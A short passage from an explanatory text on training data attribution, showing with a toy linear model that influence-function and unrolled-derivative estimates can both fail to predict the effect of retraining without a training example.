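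The two derivatives can agree and still both fail to predict the effect of removing an example. In the earlier model that predicts ax₁ + bx₂, the influence formula predicts no change from removing the second example, while cold-start retraining lowers the prediction for that example from 2 to 1. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the unrolled derivative predicts a change of −0.17, while the actual change is −0.92. After 200 steps, it predicts −0.04, while the actual change is −0.99. With more training, the unrolled derivative approaches the influence formula's estimate of zero, while the actual change approaches −1.
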